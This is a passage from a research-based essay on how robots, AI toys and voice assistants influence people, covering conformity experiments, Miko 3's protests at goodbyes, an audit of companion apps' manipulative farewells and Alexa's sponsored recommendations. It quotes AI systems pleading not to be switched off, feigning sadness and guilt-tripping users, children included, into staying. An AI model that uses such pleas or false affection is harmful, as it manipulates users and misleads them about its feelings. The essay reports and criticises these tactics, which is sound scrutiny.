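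Some of the robots' influence may have come from the adult who introduced them. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but do not think it makes the result less worrying, because a robot usually has an owner, and a person or organisation could use it to apply pressure. They also ask whether people would comply more with a robot's product recommendations than with ordinary advertising.

A child at home usually has one toy rather than a unanimous group of them. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity, so a brother who disagrees with the toy might undo much of its influence. The evidence that the robots influenced children also comes from a single experiment at one school, which nobody appears to have repeated with children.

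An earlier experiment with four Nao robots had also found that adults conformed to people but not to robots. But Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, argued that people will more often meet one robot among humans than sit alone with three. They ran the line test that way, and adults did conform. A robot that disagreed with the majority and gave the right answer also made participants more accurate, though less so than a human who did the same. The finding that adults resist therefore applies to a person alone with several robots, and a robot that joins a human majority can add to the pressure to conform.

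### Praise, blame and a plea to stay on

Cees Midden and Jaap Ham, who study persuasive technology in the Netherlands, tested whether a robot's approval could change what adults did. *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews experiments in which people programmed a simulated washing machine, choosing settings such as water temperature and spin speed. Some saw a meter showing how much electricity they had used. Others got feedback from the iCat, a robot shaped like a cat's head, which moved its lips and eyes and called their choices "fantastic" or "awful".

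The 33 participants in the first experiment saved more energy with the iCat than with the meter, and the robot's disapproval had the strongest effect. The meter gave no approval or disapproval, so in a second experiment the researchers gave some people a screen that turned red with a buzzer for wasteful settings or green with a pleasant ring for thrifty ones. The robot still worked better than the screen. People who received only praise seemed, if anything, to use more electricity.

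Disapproval again worked better than praise in later experiments with 120 and 73 participants. The same researchers, Midden and Ham, ran these with much the same machine. They had not set out to study disapproval in most of the work, but noticed the pattern and reanalysed the studies with it in mind. Participants had no real laundry to wash or bill to pay. The researchers had also asked them to save energy, so the robot was helping them with a goal they had accepted. The experiments don't show whether a scolding robot cat could push people towards a goal they had not accepted. Still, the finding suggests that, although praise is much more pleasant to live with, a controller who wanted to change behaviour would learn to make a companion sound disappointed.

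In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a robot's appeal to pity. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with a Nao robot and answering its questions about things like pizza and pasta. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off. For 43 of them, the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched the robot off despite its plea took 10 seconds on average, compared with less than five for those who heard no plea.

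The researchers had also made the robot chatty and funny for half the participants and businesslike for the rest, but this had no significant effect on whether people left it on. Among people who heard the plea and switched the robot off, those who had dealt with the businesslike version hesitated longer, for 14 seconds against six, perhaps because they did not expect a machine of that kind to be afraid. Ten minutes of joking is unlikely to create real attachment, so the result suggests that a plea can work without attachment, but not that attachment would have no effect.

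Some participants said they felt sorry for Nao or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing something wrong. Leaving it on also had no downside for them, and most people who heard the plea still switched it off. People seem to give less weight to a robot's distress when another person gives them orders. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot electric shocks, and all of them went up to the maximum despite feeling uncomfortable. The children who guarded Cayla's box were also following a person. A user alone at home with a companion that discourages goodbyes is not under orders from anyone else.

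### When children trust a robot's word

More recent experiments have tested whether children believe what a robot tells them. In a common method, a child hears a speaker name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and researchers then see whether the child accepts the speaker's name for an unfamiliar object. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, used this method with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the speaker had made mistakes, the older children distrusted both robot and human, while the younger ones trusted the human more than the robot.

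In an online experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 111 children aged three to six watched videos of a robot and a person naming objects. The children tended to follow the robot or the person if only one of them had been accurate, and leaned towards the robot if both had been. Dolan (2024) reported the study under the headline *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, which leaves out the first result.

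Children's trust in robots does not rise or fall steadily with age. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word-guessing game with a partner who gave right answers at first and then wrong ones. The older children were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults, and errors made them more sceptical. *The Minds That Matter* (2025) reports that at about seven and a half, children began to prefer a robot that could think over one that had feelings as a source of facts. For social questions, they chose the two equally often.

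Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, found that young children took a person's gaze as a sign of what that person liked but did not do the same with a robot's. This counts against the idea that children readily attribute a mind to a robot. But a talking toy can convey preferences without gaze by naming its favourites aloud, as Cayla did.

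These experiments suggest that children trust a robot more when it has been right. A device that gets its facts right could earn that trust even if its recommendations were biased. The studies did not test whether trust in what a robot calls an object carries over to its opinion of a film.

### Children with today's AI toys

The University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft AI toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026). Gabbo often responded poorly. When one five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said they were sad, it misheard and cheerfully changed the subject.

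Children showed this affection even though the toy ignored interruptions and sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that the children might just have been using their imaginations, as they do with any stuffed animal. The researchers observed play and did not test whether Gabbo could change what a child wanted or believed. Their findings make Donath's concern about the wish to please more plausible for this age group. But a child can love a toy and still ignore its advice, like the boy who called Cayla a nice doll.

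Older children challenged the same company's toys more. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, eight children aged six to eleven tried Curio's toys in two sessions in October 2025. They first worked out whether each toy was more like a friend or an authority, then became more provocative as the toys misunderstood them. The children already belonged to a university design group and knew the adults, which probably made them bolder than a child playing alone with a new toy.

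In *If My Toy Could Talk*, 76 children aged seven to nine spent two weeks with AI versions of toys they had brought from home, with characters they had chosen themselves. When a toy did not behave as they expected, they usually corrected it, persisted and tested it again, but few went back to change its settings. So they noticed faults and objected to the character, but seldom to the instructions behind it. They also had an expectation to check the toy against, and a child can't form one about a sponsor she has never heard of.

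### When a robot or speaker advertises

DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots*, asked 62 children aged nine to twelve to design rules for advertising by robots. The children preferred robots to mention products in casual conversation, which they thought would be more pleasant and more relevant to them. Advertising is hardest to recognise in this form, so a company that followed the children's wishes could deceive them more effectively.

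Adults tend to resent advertisements from a voice assistant when they recognise them as advertisements. *Reducing Reactance to Ads by Voice Assistants* describes an experiment with 405 people in which letting users customise the advertisements reduced this resistance. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, studied product recommendations and suggested that designers let users choose the voice, which could make the assistant more comfortable to use and increase engagement. In both cases, giving users some control might also serve the advertiser, because people who have picked the voice and the topics may object less while the company still decides which products to promote.

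There is still little evidence on this question. Brinson, Holiday and George (2024) noted that research on how an assistant's promotional messages affect attitudes and purchases was limited, although Americans were already buying nearly $20 billion of goods and services a year by voice. None of these studies gave a child a toy that praised a product and then measured what the child asked for. Research on hidden advertisements in chatbot text and on political persuasion by language models can help show how words influence people, but not what a doll's face or a year of bedtime stories adds to that influence.

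### Small studies, harmless tasks and months at home

Experiments of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose a doll's praise raised the share of children choosing one of two equally appealing films from 50 to 55 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,560 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard. Williams and colleagues had 12 with the doll and 14 without a partner. Among 10,000 children, a five-point shift would mean 500 extra choices for the favoured film. A film studio could therefore make money from an effect too small for laboratory studies of this kind to detect.

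The tasks were also designed to be safe. Children judged imaginary misbehaviour or the length of a line, and adults ran a pretend wash or decided whether to leave a robot switched on for a few minutes. People may agree with a robot more easily when nothing depends on the answer, and would presumably take more care over their own money. But participants knew they were in a study, with a researcher nearby, which gave them more reason to suspect a trick than people have at home.

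Williams and colleagues expect a toy's influence to grow with the time a child spends with it, with good reason. The child may become attached to the toy. If it is usually right, she has increasing reason to believe it. A toy with a memory can also learn which remarks interest her. Over time, any toy has hundreds of chances to mention the same film, mostly when no adult is listening.

Other changes would weaken the influence. Some of the conformity in these experiments may have come from curiosity about a new machine, which would fade over time. Months of use would expose a toy's mistakes, and mistakes made the older children in Flanagan's experiment more sceptical. Children also stop using many toys altogether.

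The influence experiments described here don't show which of these effects is stronger, because each measured a response within a single short encounter. I can only guess, but the outcome probably depends on the child's age and the toy. A five-year-old with a reliable, affectionate bear would become easier to influence, while a nine-year-old whose bear keeps mishearing her would become harder to influence.

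## Miko 3 and AI companions that discourage goodbyes

Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels for children aged five to ten. Its screen shows an expressive face and plays videos, and it can chat, tell stories and run educational games. Its maker, also called Miko, advertised it as "built to be your new best friend", and a card in the box began "Dear best buddy". *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), gave the price as $199 and listed Walmart, Target, Kohl's and Amazon among the shops that sold it.

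A subscription called Miko Max cost another $14.99 a month or $99 a year. It added games, video streaming and branded content from Disney and Mattel. A family that kept it for three years at the annual rate would pay $297, about one and a half times the price of the robot.

### What testers heard when they tried to leave

In 2025, PIRG researchers told Miko 3 in several ways that they were leaving. When one said "I have to go now", the robot said it was ready to come along. When a researcher asked permission to leave, it showed a scared face, rocked its body as if shaking its head, and suggested another activity. When a researcher simply said they were leaving, it said "No" and promised to stay. Asked how it would feel if the researcher left, it said it would be very sad and added, "You mean a lot to me".

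Curio's Grok, a rocket-shaped plush toy unrelated to the chatbot of that name, also sometimes protested. It answered one goodbye with "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead. FoloToy's bear only told the researchers it would be there when they came back, and the other two toys sometimes said this too. Murray and colleagues present these replies as a sample and do not say how often each kind occurred.

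Some of Miko 3's replies look more like mistakes than pleas to stay. When a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends", the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues found this perhaps the most disconcerting response, but could not tell whether anyone had intended it. The word "play" may have triggered a command to play music. Common Sense Media recorded a similar error, in which Miko 3 mistook a tester's remark about sitting down for a song title, played "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and resumed it each time the tester pressed stop. Such errors can delay a child who wants to leave, but they are not evidence of what the company intended.

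Mishearing does not explain the affectionate replies. When a tester from Common Sense Media said they looked forward to their chats, Miko 3 answered that the chats made it happy too. It also agreed to talk all night. When the tester confessed to a crush, it said that it was blushing and that it wished it could hold hands. The testers were trying to get such answers, as was the PIRG researcher who asked about the robot's feelings. But a six-year-old might well ask the same questions, and the robot could have answered kindly that it does not get lonely.

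The robot's memory was much weaker than its declarations of friendship suggested. A PIRG researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue, but when he immediately asked it to name that colour, it could not answer. A separate chat mode could retain such facts, but only for a few exchanges.

### How the robot offered things to buy

After each exchange, Miko 3's screen displayed four things the child could say or do next. The fourth was sometimes "Please open Disney Stories" or "Please open Barbie Vlogger", even if the family didn't have the Miko Max subscription that both required. The suggestions were worded as the child's own request, and a child without the subscription who tapped one would then have to ask a parent to pay for it. Miko had a clear commercial interest in these suggestions because it sold the subscription, whereas investigators never established who gained from the Cayla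 doll's praise of Disney.

The robot also gave children "gems" for each day they used it. They could exchange the gems for stickers, and a long list of greyed-out stickers showed how many more gems they needed for each one.

Miko advertised screen-time limits as a benefit of its paid subscription, Miko Max. PIRG's researchers subscribed and set a limit of 30 minutes a day with a break every 15 minutes, but the robot carried on past both because the limits applied only to a section of the phone app. The app's weekly report was also wrong, showing 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. These faults may be the result of hurried development and not a strategy, but both favoured longer use, because parents could not cap time on the robot and the app under-reported it.

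### Why a plea is worth making

Fairplay, a campaign group that complained about Cayla under an earlier name, describes a commercial motive for building relationships between toys and children in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025). Companies can use what children tell a toy to make it more lifelike, which helps it build a relationship with the child, and then use that relationship to sell products and services.

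Unlike a new game or a discount, a plea to stay costs the company almost nothing, because it is only a dozen words from a model that is already running. As a hypothetical example, if a company has 10,000 subscribers at $99 a year and its robot's pleas persuade one more family in every hundred to renew, the company earns an extra $9,900 a year.

An app that carries advertisements earns more the longer people use it, but a toymaker that charges a flat subscription has to pay for the computing behind each conversation. It would profit most from a child who loves the robot but seldom talks to it. Time spent matters to such a company mainly as a sign that the child would miss the robot if her parents cancelled. But if the company sets its staff a target for minutes of use, the robot may end up pleading with children to stay, even if nobody asked for that. The testers had no access to Miko's internal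 targets, so it is unclear whether this happened at Miko.

A child who is told that her best friend will be sad if she leaves has a reason to stay even if she isn't enjoying the game. The reason is false, because nobody will be sad, and this makes the plea manipulative in a way that offering another story is not. Parents also say such things on behalf of teddy bears, but a parent can use the teddy to tell the child it is bedtime too.

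In testimony quoted by Murray and colleagues, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that bots which interfere with young children's bonds with their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". This is a prediction from attachment theory, because the toys are too new for anyone to have studied children who grew up with them.

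### Three ways a plea could get into a robot

Someone at the company may have written the line. A company may instead have given the language model an instruction, such as to act as the child's devoted friend or to keep the conversation going, and the model then composed the plea itself. Or the model may have picked up the habit from the human writing it learned from, in which friends often say they are sorry to part. In that case a toymaker could get pleas without ever having thought about goodbyes. (The same puzzle arises over the political answers of Miiloo, a Chinese-made toy.)

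Miko 3's replies varied, whereas a scripted line would recur word for word. This suggests that a language model generated them, although somebody must have designed the scared face. In two of the replies that PIRG recorded, the robot called itself the researcher's "companion", a word that children rarely use for their friends but that Miko used in its marketing. This suggests, but does not prove, that an instruction told the robot to act as a companion.

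An experiment could separate the second origin from the third. It would send the same 200 goodbyes to the supplier's model with no instructions, with the company's full system prompt, and with that prompt minus its sentences about friendship. If the model's replies without instructions contained pleas as often as the robot's, the pleas came from the model's training. If removing the sentences about friendship eliminated the pleas, those sentences caused them. Outsiders cannot run this test on Miko 3 because they lack the system prompt. They also do not know for certain who the supplier is, because neither the robot's packaging nor its product page named the model.

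Showing intent would take other evidence, such as staff messages or records of a company trial comparing how long children stayed after different goodbyes. The company's response when it learns that its robot pleads with children is also evidence. If it keeps the pleas because they raise use, it has adopted them, whatever their origin.

### The 2026 retest and Miko's reply

PIRG tested Miko 3 again for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November 2026. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the robot was less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and that they noted its chatbot could be switched off entirely. She gives no figures for either year, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The change shows that a talking robot does not need to protest so often, whether Miko changed its instructions after the criticism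 or a newer model behaved differently.

Miko told Giella that the robot had "safety, privacy and parental control at its core", and that PIRG's new report had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. Miko does not mention goodbyes in the statement as Giella quotes it. Safety guardrails of this kind keep a toy from discussing subjects such as sex and weapons, but they don't necessarily stop it from telling a child that it will be sad without them.

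As with Cayla, the news also focused on obviously dangerous faults more than on a toy's attempts to influence children. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that PIRG had tested seven toys, and described a panda that listed ten places to find knives and a bunny that gave sexual advice. It did not mention Miko 3. In early December, after more than 150 groups and experts had called for retailers to stop selling chatbot toys for children, Amazon removed products from Miko, Curio and at least six other brands. Amazon said that sellers of AI toys needed prior approval and had to meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

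### How often companion apps resist a goodbye

The best evidence on such pleas comes from companion chatbots for adults. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They found goodbyes in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other collections. The share rose with conversation length and exceeded half for some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

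The researchers then tested six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye. They call these "real farewells", although no real users took part. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies, judged which were manipulative, and agreed on nearly all.

PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59 per cent of the time, and Talkie's 57 per cent. The figure was 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

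The word "manipulative" covers a wide range here. The most common type, about a third of the total, made users feel that they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which people often say without being manipulative. At the other extreme, characters described physically holding the user back. Some of these apps let users create characters for others to talk to, so a possessive boyfriend may be behaving as an amateur author intended, but the company still decides which characters to put in front of people.

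Flourish's score shows that a companion chatbot doesn't have to discourage goodbyes. It doesn't prove that Flourish's gentler business model was the cause, because the apps also differed in their language models and characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the lines came from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers knew how common they were.

### What the pleas did to people

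De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted by text for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants then sent a ready-made goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and did not know that staying would earn them extra pay.

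| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average seconds spent after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
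| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used two tactics. A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3 per cent. The experiment did not test it.

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" line. The increase is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral farewell. The same line kept people 82 seconds longer.

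Participants then rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" line increased messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, since people often wrote back briefly to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the increase itself, because people reported their feelings afterwards and the researchers could not randomly assign those feelings.

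The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three-quarters of the participants in these repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One told the chatbot to take care of itself. When the chatbot pretended to grab another participant's arm, that person offered to come back after eight in the evening. A less polite participant asked, "Are you threatening me?"

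Part of the "one more thing" effect may be ordinary manners, since almost anyone would answer such an unfinished remark by asking what the thing is. A comparison with a harmless unfinished remark, such as a question about the weather, would have shown how much the emotional hook added. Participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and may have been in less of a hurry than people who needed to leave.

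The second experiment tested the "one more thing" line with 1,160 people, after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both. People who saw it were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than that group did.

### What the tactics cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated it on 100-point scales. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after a reply in which the app's companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after "I need you". Their intention to speak badly of the app averaged 35, 67 and 62 after the same three replies. The arm-grabbing and "I need you" replies also made people more willing to hold the company legally liable. Pressure to respond had smaller effects, and "You're leaving already?"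 had almost none.

The "one more thing" line was by far the most effective at keeping people, yet it made them no more likely to want to leave the app or criticise it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics work because people do not notice them, but participants rated this line, too, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed the manipulation and not minded much, so concern for reputation may not stop companies from using it. A company that tracked both usage and complaints would drop the needy lines and keep this one. However, participants were stating what they would do with an imagined app, and real users who have paid for a year might behave differently.

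### From adults at a keyboard to children with a robot

None of the participants were children, and none interacted with a robot. The curiosity effect seems the most likely to carry over to children with robots, because it required no attachment and only five minutes of interaction. A child who is told that a robot has one more thing to say will probably want to hear it.

Guilt might matter more for children than it did for these adults, who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A child may have slept beside her toy for months and believe that it has feelings. In Horstmann's experiment, some adults left a robot on after it begged them not to switch it off, which suggests that a physical robot's plea can work even on people who know it has no feelings. But the children who scolded Cayla for suggesting that they open a box were willing to defy a toy. The effect of guilt on children needs testing,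 and it would be easy to design a harmless experiment in which half of them hear a neutral farewell and the rest hear a mildly reluctant one.

A company risks less by discouraging goodbyes when its users are children. Adults who disliked Jessie's neediness could delete the app and complain online. A child cannot cancel a subscription, and may tell her parents only that the robot loves her. Miko's app gave parents no transcripts from which they could learn more. Parents also end many play sessions themselves, by calling a child to dinner. A plea at that moment may keep the child for only a few more seconds, but it makes the parent seem to be upsetting the robot.

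### Paying to keep a companion

Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, has raised the related concern that a company can charge owners to keep a robot they love running. The bill puts pressure on owners even if the robot says nothing. Owners of Sony's newer AIBO face such a bill when their free years of cloud service run out.

Bondu, a plush AI toy, shows an early form of this. Common Sense Media found that families had to enter credit card details for a free subscription trial before they could use it. When a tester raised concerns about using the toy too much, it insisted, "I'm real as your friend". It also sent several messages to restart the conversation when a tester, whose account listed an age of six, ignored it.

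Common Sense Media also reports that toys sold as always available can limit free use to 30 hours a month. That is about an hour a day, more than many children would want, and the organisation does not describe any family reaching the limit. But the limit most affects the children who are most attached to their toys.

A fee is not exploitative in itself, because someone must pay for the servers. Companies can also take away something people love when no fee is involved. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported something like grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. The problem in both cases is that buyers become attached before they know the terms. Makers could give up much of their power over buyers by stating at the time of sale what the companion will cost for the next five years and what will still work if the family stops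 paying.

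## Amazon's Alexa, an assistant owned by a shop

Alexa is the voice assistant that Amazon introduced in 2014 with the Echo, a speaker that answers questions, sets timers, plays music and places orders. Later models called Echo Show added a screen. Amazon controls Alexa, runs the shop that receives the orders, and sells advertising to the brands in that shop. It has an obvious commercial interest in what users buy, but it is much harder to tell how often that interest has changed their purchases.

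### Why Amazon sold speakers cheaply

Discussing Amazon's tablets in 2012, its founder, Jeff Bezos, said the company wanted to make money when people used its devices, not when they bought them. The Echo followed the same plan. By 2016 Amazon was selling a small version for $50 and hoping to earn more from later purchases and services.

If Amazon loses $20 on a speaker and makes 5 cents of profit on each dollar of goods it sells, the household must spend $400 more than it otherwise would have for Amazon to recover the loss. eMarketer's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+* repeated a *Wall Street Journal* figure that Amazon lost more than $25 billion on all its devices, not just the Echo, between 2017 and 2021, or about $5 billion a year.

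Amazon now also charges for Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on generative AI. According to Amazon (2026), it costs $19.99 a month but has been free with Prime, the company's membership scheme, since February 2026. Prime members have already paid for delivery, so the offer puts Alexa+ in homes with a reason to shop at Amazon.

Amazon sought advertising income as well as the fee. In July 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that advertisements in longer conversations with Alexa+ could help people discover products and serve as "a lever to drive revenue", Straight Arrow News reported in *Amazon’s CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations*. Advertising can cover the loss on a cheap speaker more easily than retail can. An extra advertisement costs almost nothing to show, so about $20 of advertising income could cover the $20 loss, which would otherwise take $400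 of extra shopping. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside*, put Amazon's advertising revenue at $78 billion a year, up from $2.95 billion in 2016. Most of Amazon's advertising is unrelated to Alexa, so the total does not show how much the assistant earns.

### One spoken product instead of a page

Someone who tells Alexa to "order batteries" leaves the choice of product to Amazon. On a web page she could see dozens of batteries, compare their prices and notice which ones had a "sponsored" label. Reading out 50 products at eight seconds each would take almost seven minutes, so a voice assistant has to pick a few, or only one.

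This makes a biased recommendation more harmful to the user. In the earlier example, option A is worth 10 to the user and option B is worth 9. If a web page puts B at the top but half of shoppers scroll down and choose A, the average loss is half a point. A shopper who hears only about B loses the full point unless she asks what else there is.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) audited Alexa's product choices in *Alexa, in you, I trust!* At the time, Alexa usually described one product, gave a reason such as "a top result", and offered to add it to the cart. The researchers tried 1,000 product searches. In nearly 68 per cent of them, Amazon's desktop search ranked at least one other product above the one Alexa chose. They also surveyed people about 30 searches where Alexa's choice differed from the top desktop result, and participants preferred the desktop result about 73 per cent of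 the time.

So Alexa often chose a product that people would not have picked from a page. The audit does not show that Amazon profited from the difference. Alexa may have favoured products that arrive quickly or that few customers return. Amazon also controls the desktop ranking, so that is not neutral either. An auditor would need to know what Amazon earns from each product to demonstrate a commercial bias.

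The newer assistant offers more choice. In May 2026 Amazon merged Alexa+ with Rufus, its typed shopping assistant, to form Alexa for Shopping. Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, cites April 2026 research by Workflow Labs, which found that Amazon's shopping assistant reduced a page of about 50 products to about five. Five options are far better than one for comparing prices, but shoppers still don't see the brand in sixth place.

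Since 6 November, some American customers have also been able to order by text message. One of Amazon's sample messages asks for dog food, a present for a sister and paper towels, without naming any brands. In *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, Rijo (2026) points out that a text has room for only a few products, and that Amazon has not said whether advertising will appear in these conversations. The assistant can also set up a weekly grocery order, so a brand that wins the first unbranded request could make 51 more sales in a year without competing again.

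Amazon has published one figure on how often people accept Alexa's first suggestion, though it concerns films and television. In August 2026 Amazon said that customers using Alexa+ on Fire TV, its television device, were picking the top recommendation "over 40% more" than with the original Alexa. As Rijo notes, the company gave no starting rate. The rise could have been from 10 to 14 per cent or from 50 to 70 per cent.

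The claim may not mean that people accept a larger share of recommendations. Amazon also said that customers had nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+. If "40% more" refers to the number of picks, and searches doubled along with conversations, then the share of searches ending in the top pick fell by almost a third. If the share did rise, the reason may be that the recommendations got better.

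### Unprompted suggestions and advertisements on screens

Alexa has sometimes followed an answer with an unrequested suggestion that begins "By the way". The person hearing it was not shopping and so has no alternatives in mind. According to Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless* (2025), ads on the Echo Show used to appear mostly in these suggestions and in shopping lists, with occasional audio ads during music. In 2025 owners began to complain of many more ads, including full-screen ones between their own photographs.

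Amazon Ads' *Alexa Home Screen*, a guide for advertisers, describes how a home-screen advertisement adapts to the user's distance. When she is more than four feet away, the advertisement fills the screen, in rotation with the weather, recipes and news. When she comes closer, Alexa+ shrinks it to one card in a grid. The screen is therefore most useful up close and works as a small billboard for the rest of the room. Amazon offers these advertisements in 21 countries, and advertisers cannot remove the "Sponsored" label.

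A writer for Engadget found the adverts on an Echo Show so irritating that they unplugged it and planned to leave it on the pavement with a "free" sign. In a statement added to the article, *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)* (2025), Amazon said that advertising was "a small part of the experience" and that customers could swipe past anything they disliked. However, each swipe skips only one card and does not turn off the advertising.

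Complaints like these show that the advertisements annoy people, but they don't show whether the advertisements sell anything. They also show that people notice the advertisements, which makes a labelled advertisement much less manipulative than a biased recommendation. Screens remain central to Amazon's plans. In October 2026 the company announced five new Alexa devices, including a 16-inch display and a digital photo frame.

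### Paid products in the conversation

Amazon began putting paid products into Alexa+'s answers in August 2025. In *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025), Amazon Ads told advertisers that customers who asked for recommendations would get a mix of sponsored and unpaid ones, at first only on the Echo Show. In April 2026, Amazon added sponsored films and programmes to Alexa+'s answers about what to watch, according to Amazon Ads' *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available* (2026). These appear only on devices with screens, according to PPC Land, Rijo's trade publication.

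By June 2026 Amazon was also selling spoken advertisements. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes a format, available as audio or as a still image, that will "introduce brand messaging into personalized, natural dialogue". Amazon automatically enrols companies that already run sponsored advertisements on its site. Its example is a customer who tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their child's room, which it calls "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". Amazon has a reason to mention a lamp whose maker will pay, whether or not it is the best one.

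On a screen, a label can stay next to the lamp while the parent looks at it. A spoken disclosure is over in a second, and Amazon Ads does not explain in the announcement how Alexa tells a listener that a company has paid. Some Echo Show advertisements also let the customer complete the purchase. Charlotte Maines, Alexa's vice president for content and advertising, said that a customer could go from curiosity to a purchase "in a single conversation", according to Amazon Ads. This is convenient, but it also removes the pause in which she might have checked another shop. (Paid placement in the answers of general chatbots raises similar problems.)

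Amazon's evidence that conversational advertising works comes mostly from typed shopping and mostly compares different groups of shoppers. In July 2026 Jassy said that shoppers who clicked a "Sponsored Prompt", an advertisement that opens a conversation about a product, were 48 per cent more likely to buy and spent 21 per cent more. Marketing Dive had earlier reported a similar claim that Rufus users were 60 per cent more likely to buy. But someone who clicks on a question about a camera probably already wanted a camera. Amazon Ads also says that adding a prompt to one type of advertisement raises sales from it by 6 per cent. This figure compares advertisements rather than shoppers, so it is probably closer to the real effect, although Amazon does not explain its method.

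### How requests to an Echo affected advertising elsewhere

A request to Alexa can also affect the advertisements a person sees later on other websites. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested this with ten invented customers, each with a separate Echo speaker, Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. They gave nine of the customers an interest, such as fashion, pets or religion, by installing the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps on that subject and having a computer voice speak commands to the apps. The tenth customer was the control, with no apps and no commands.

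The researchers then used each browser profile to visit websites whose advertising auctions show the bids in the browser. Advertisers usually bid more for people they know something about, so higher bids would suggest that information from the speaker had reached advertisers.

Installing the apps made no clear difference. After the spoken commands, the median bid for each of the nine invented customers was between 1.9 and 5.2 times the control's. The increase was statistically significant for six of them, but not for the customers interested in smart homes, wine or health. Iqbal and colleagues also report bids "as much as 30×" higher, but this compares the largest bids for the health customer with the control's average. The typical bid for that customer was only about twice the control's.

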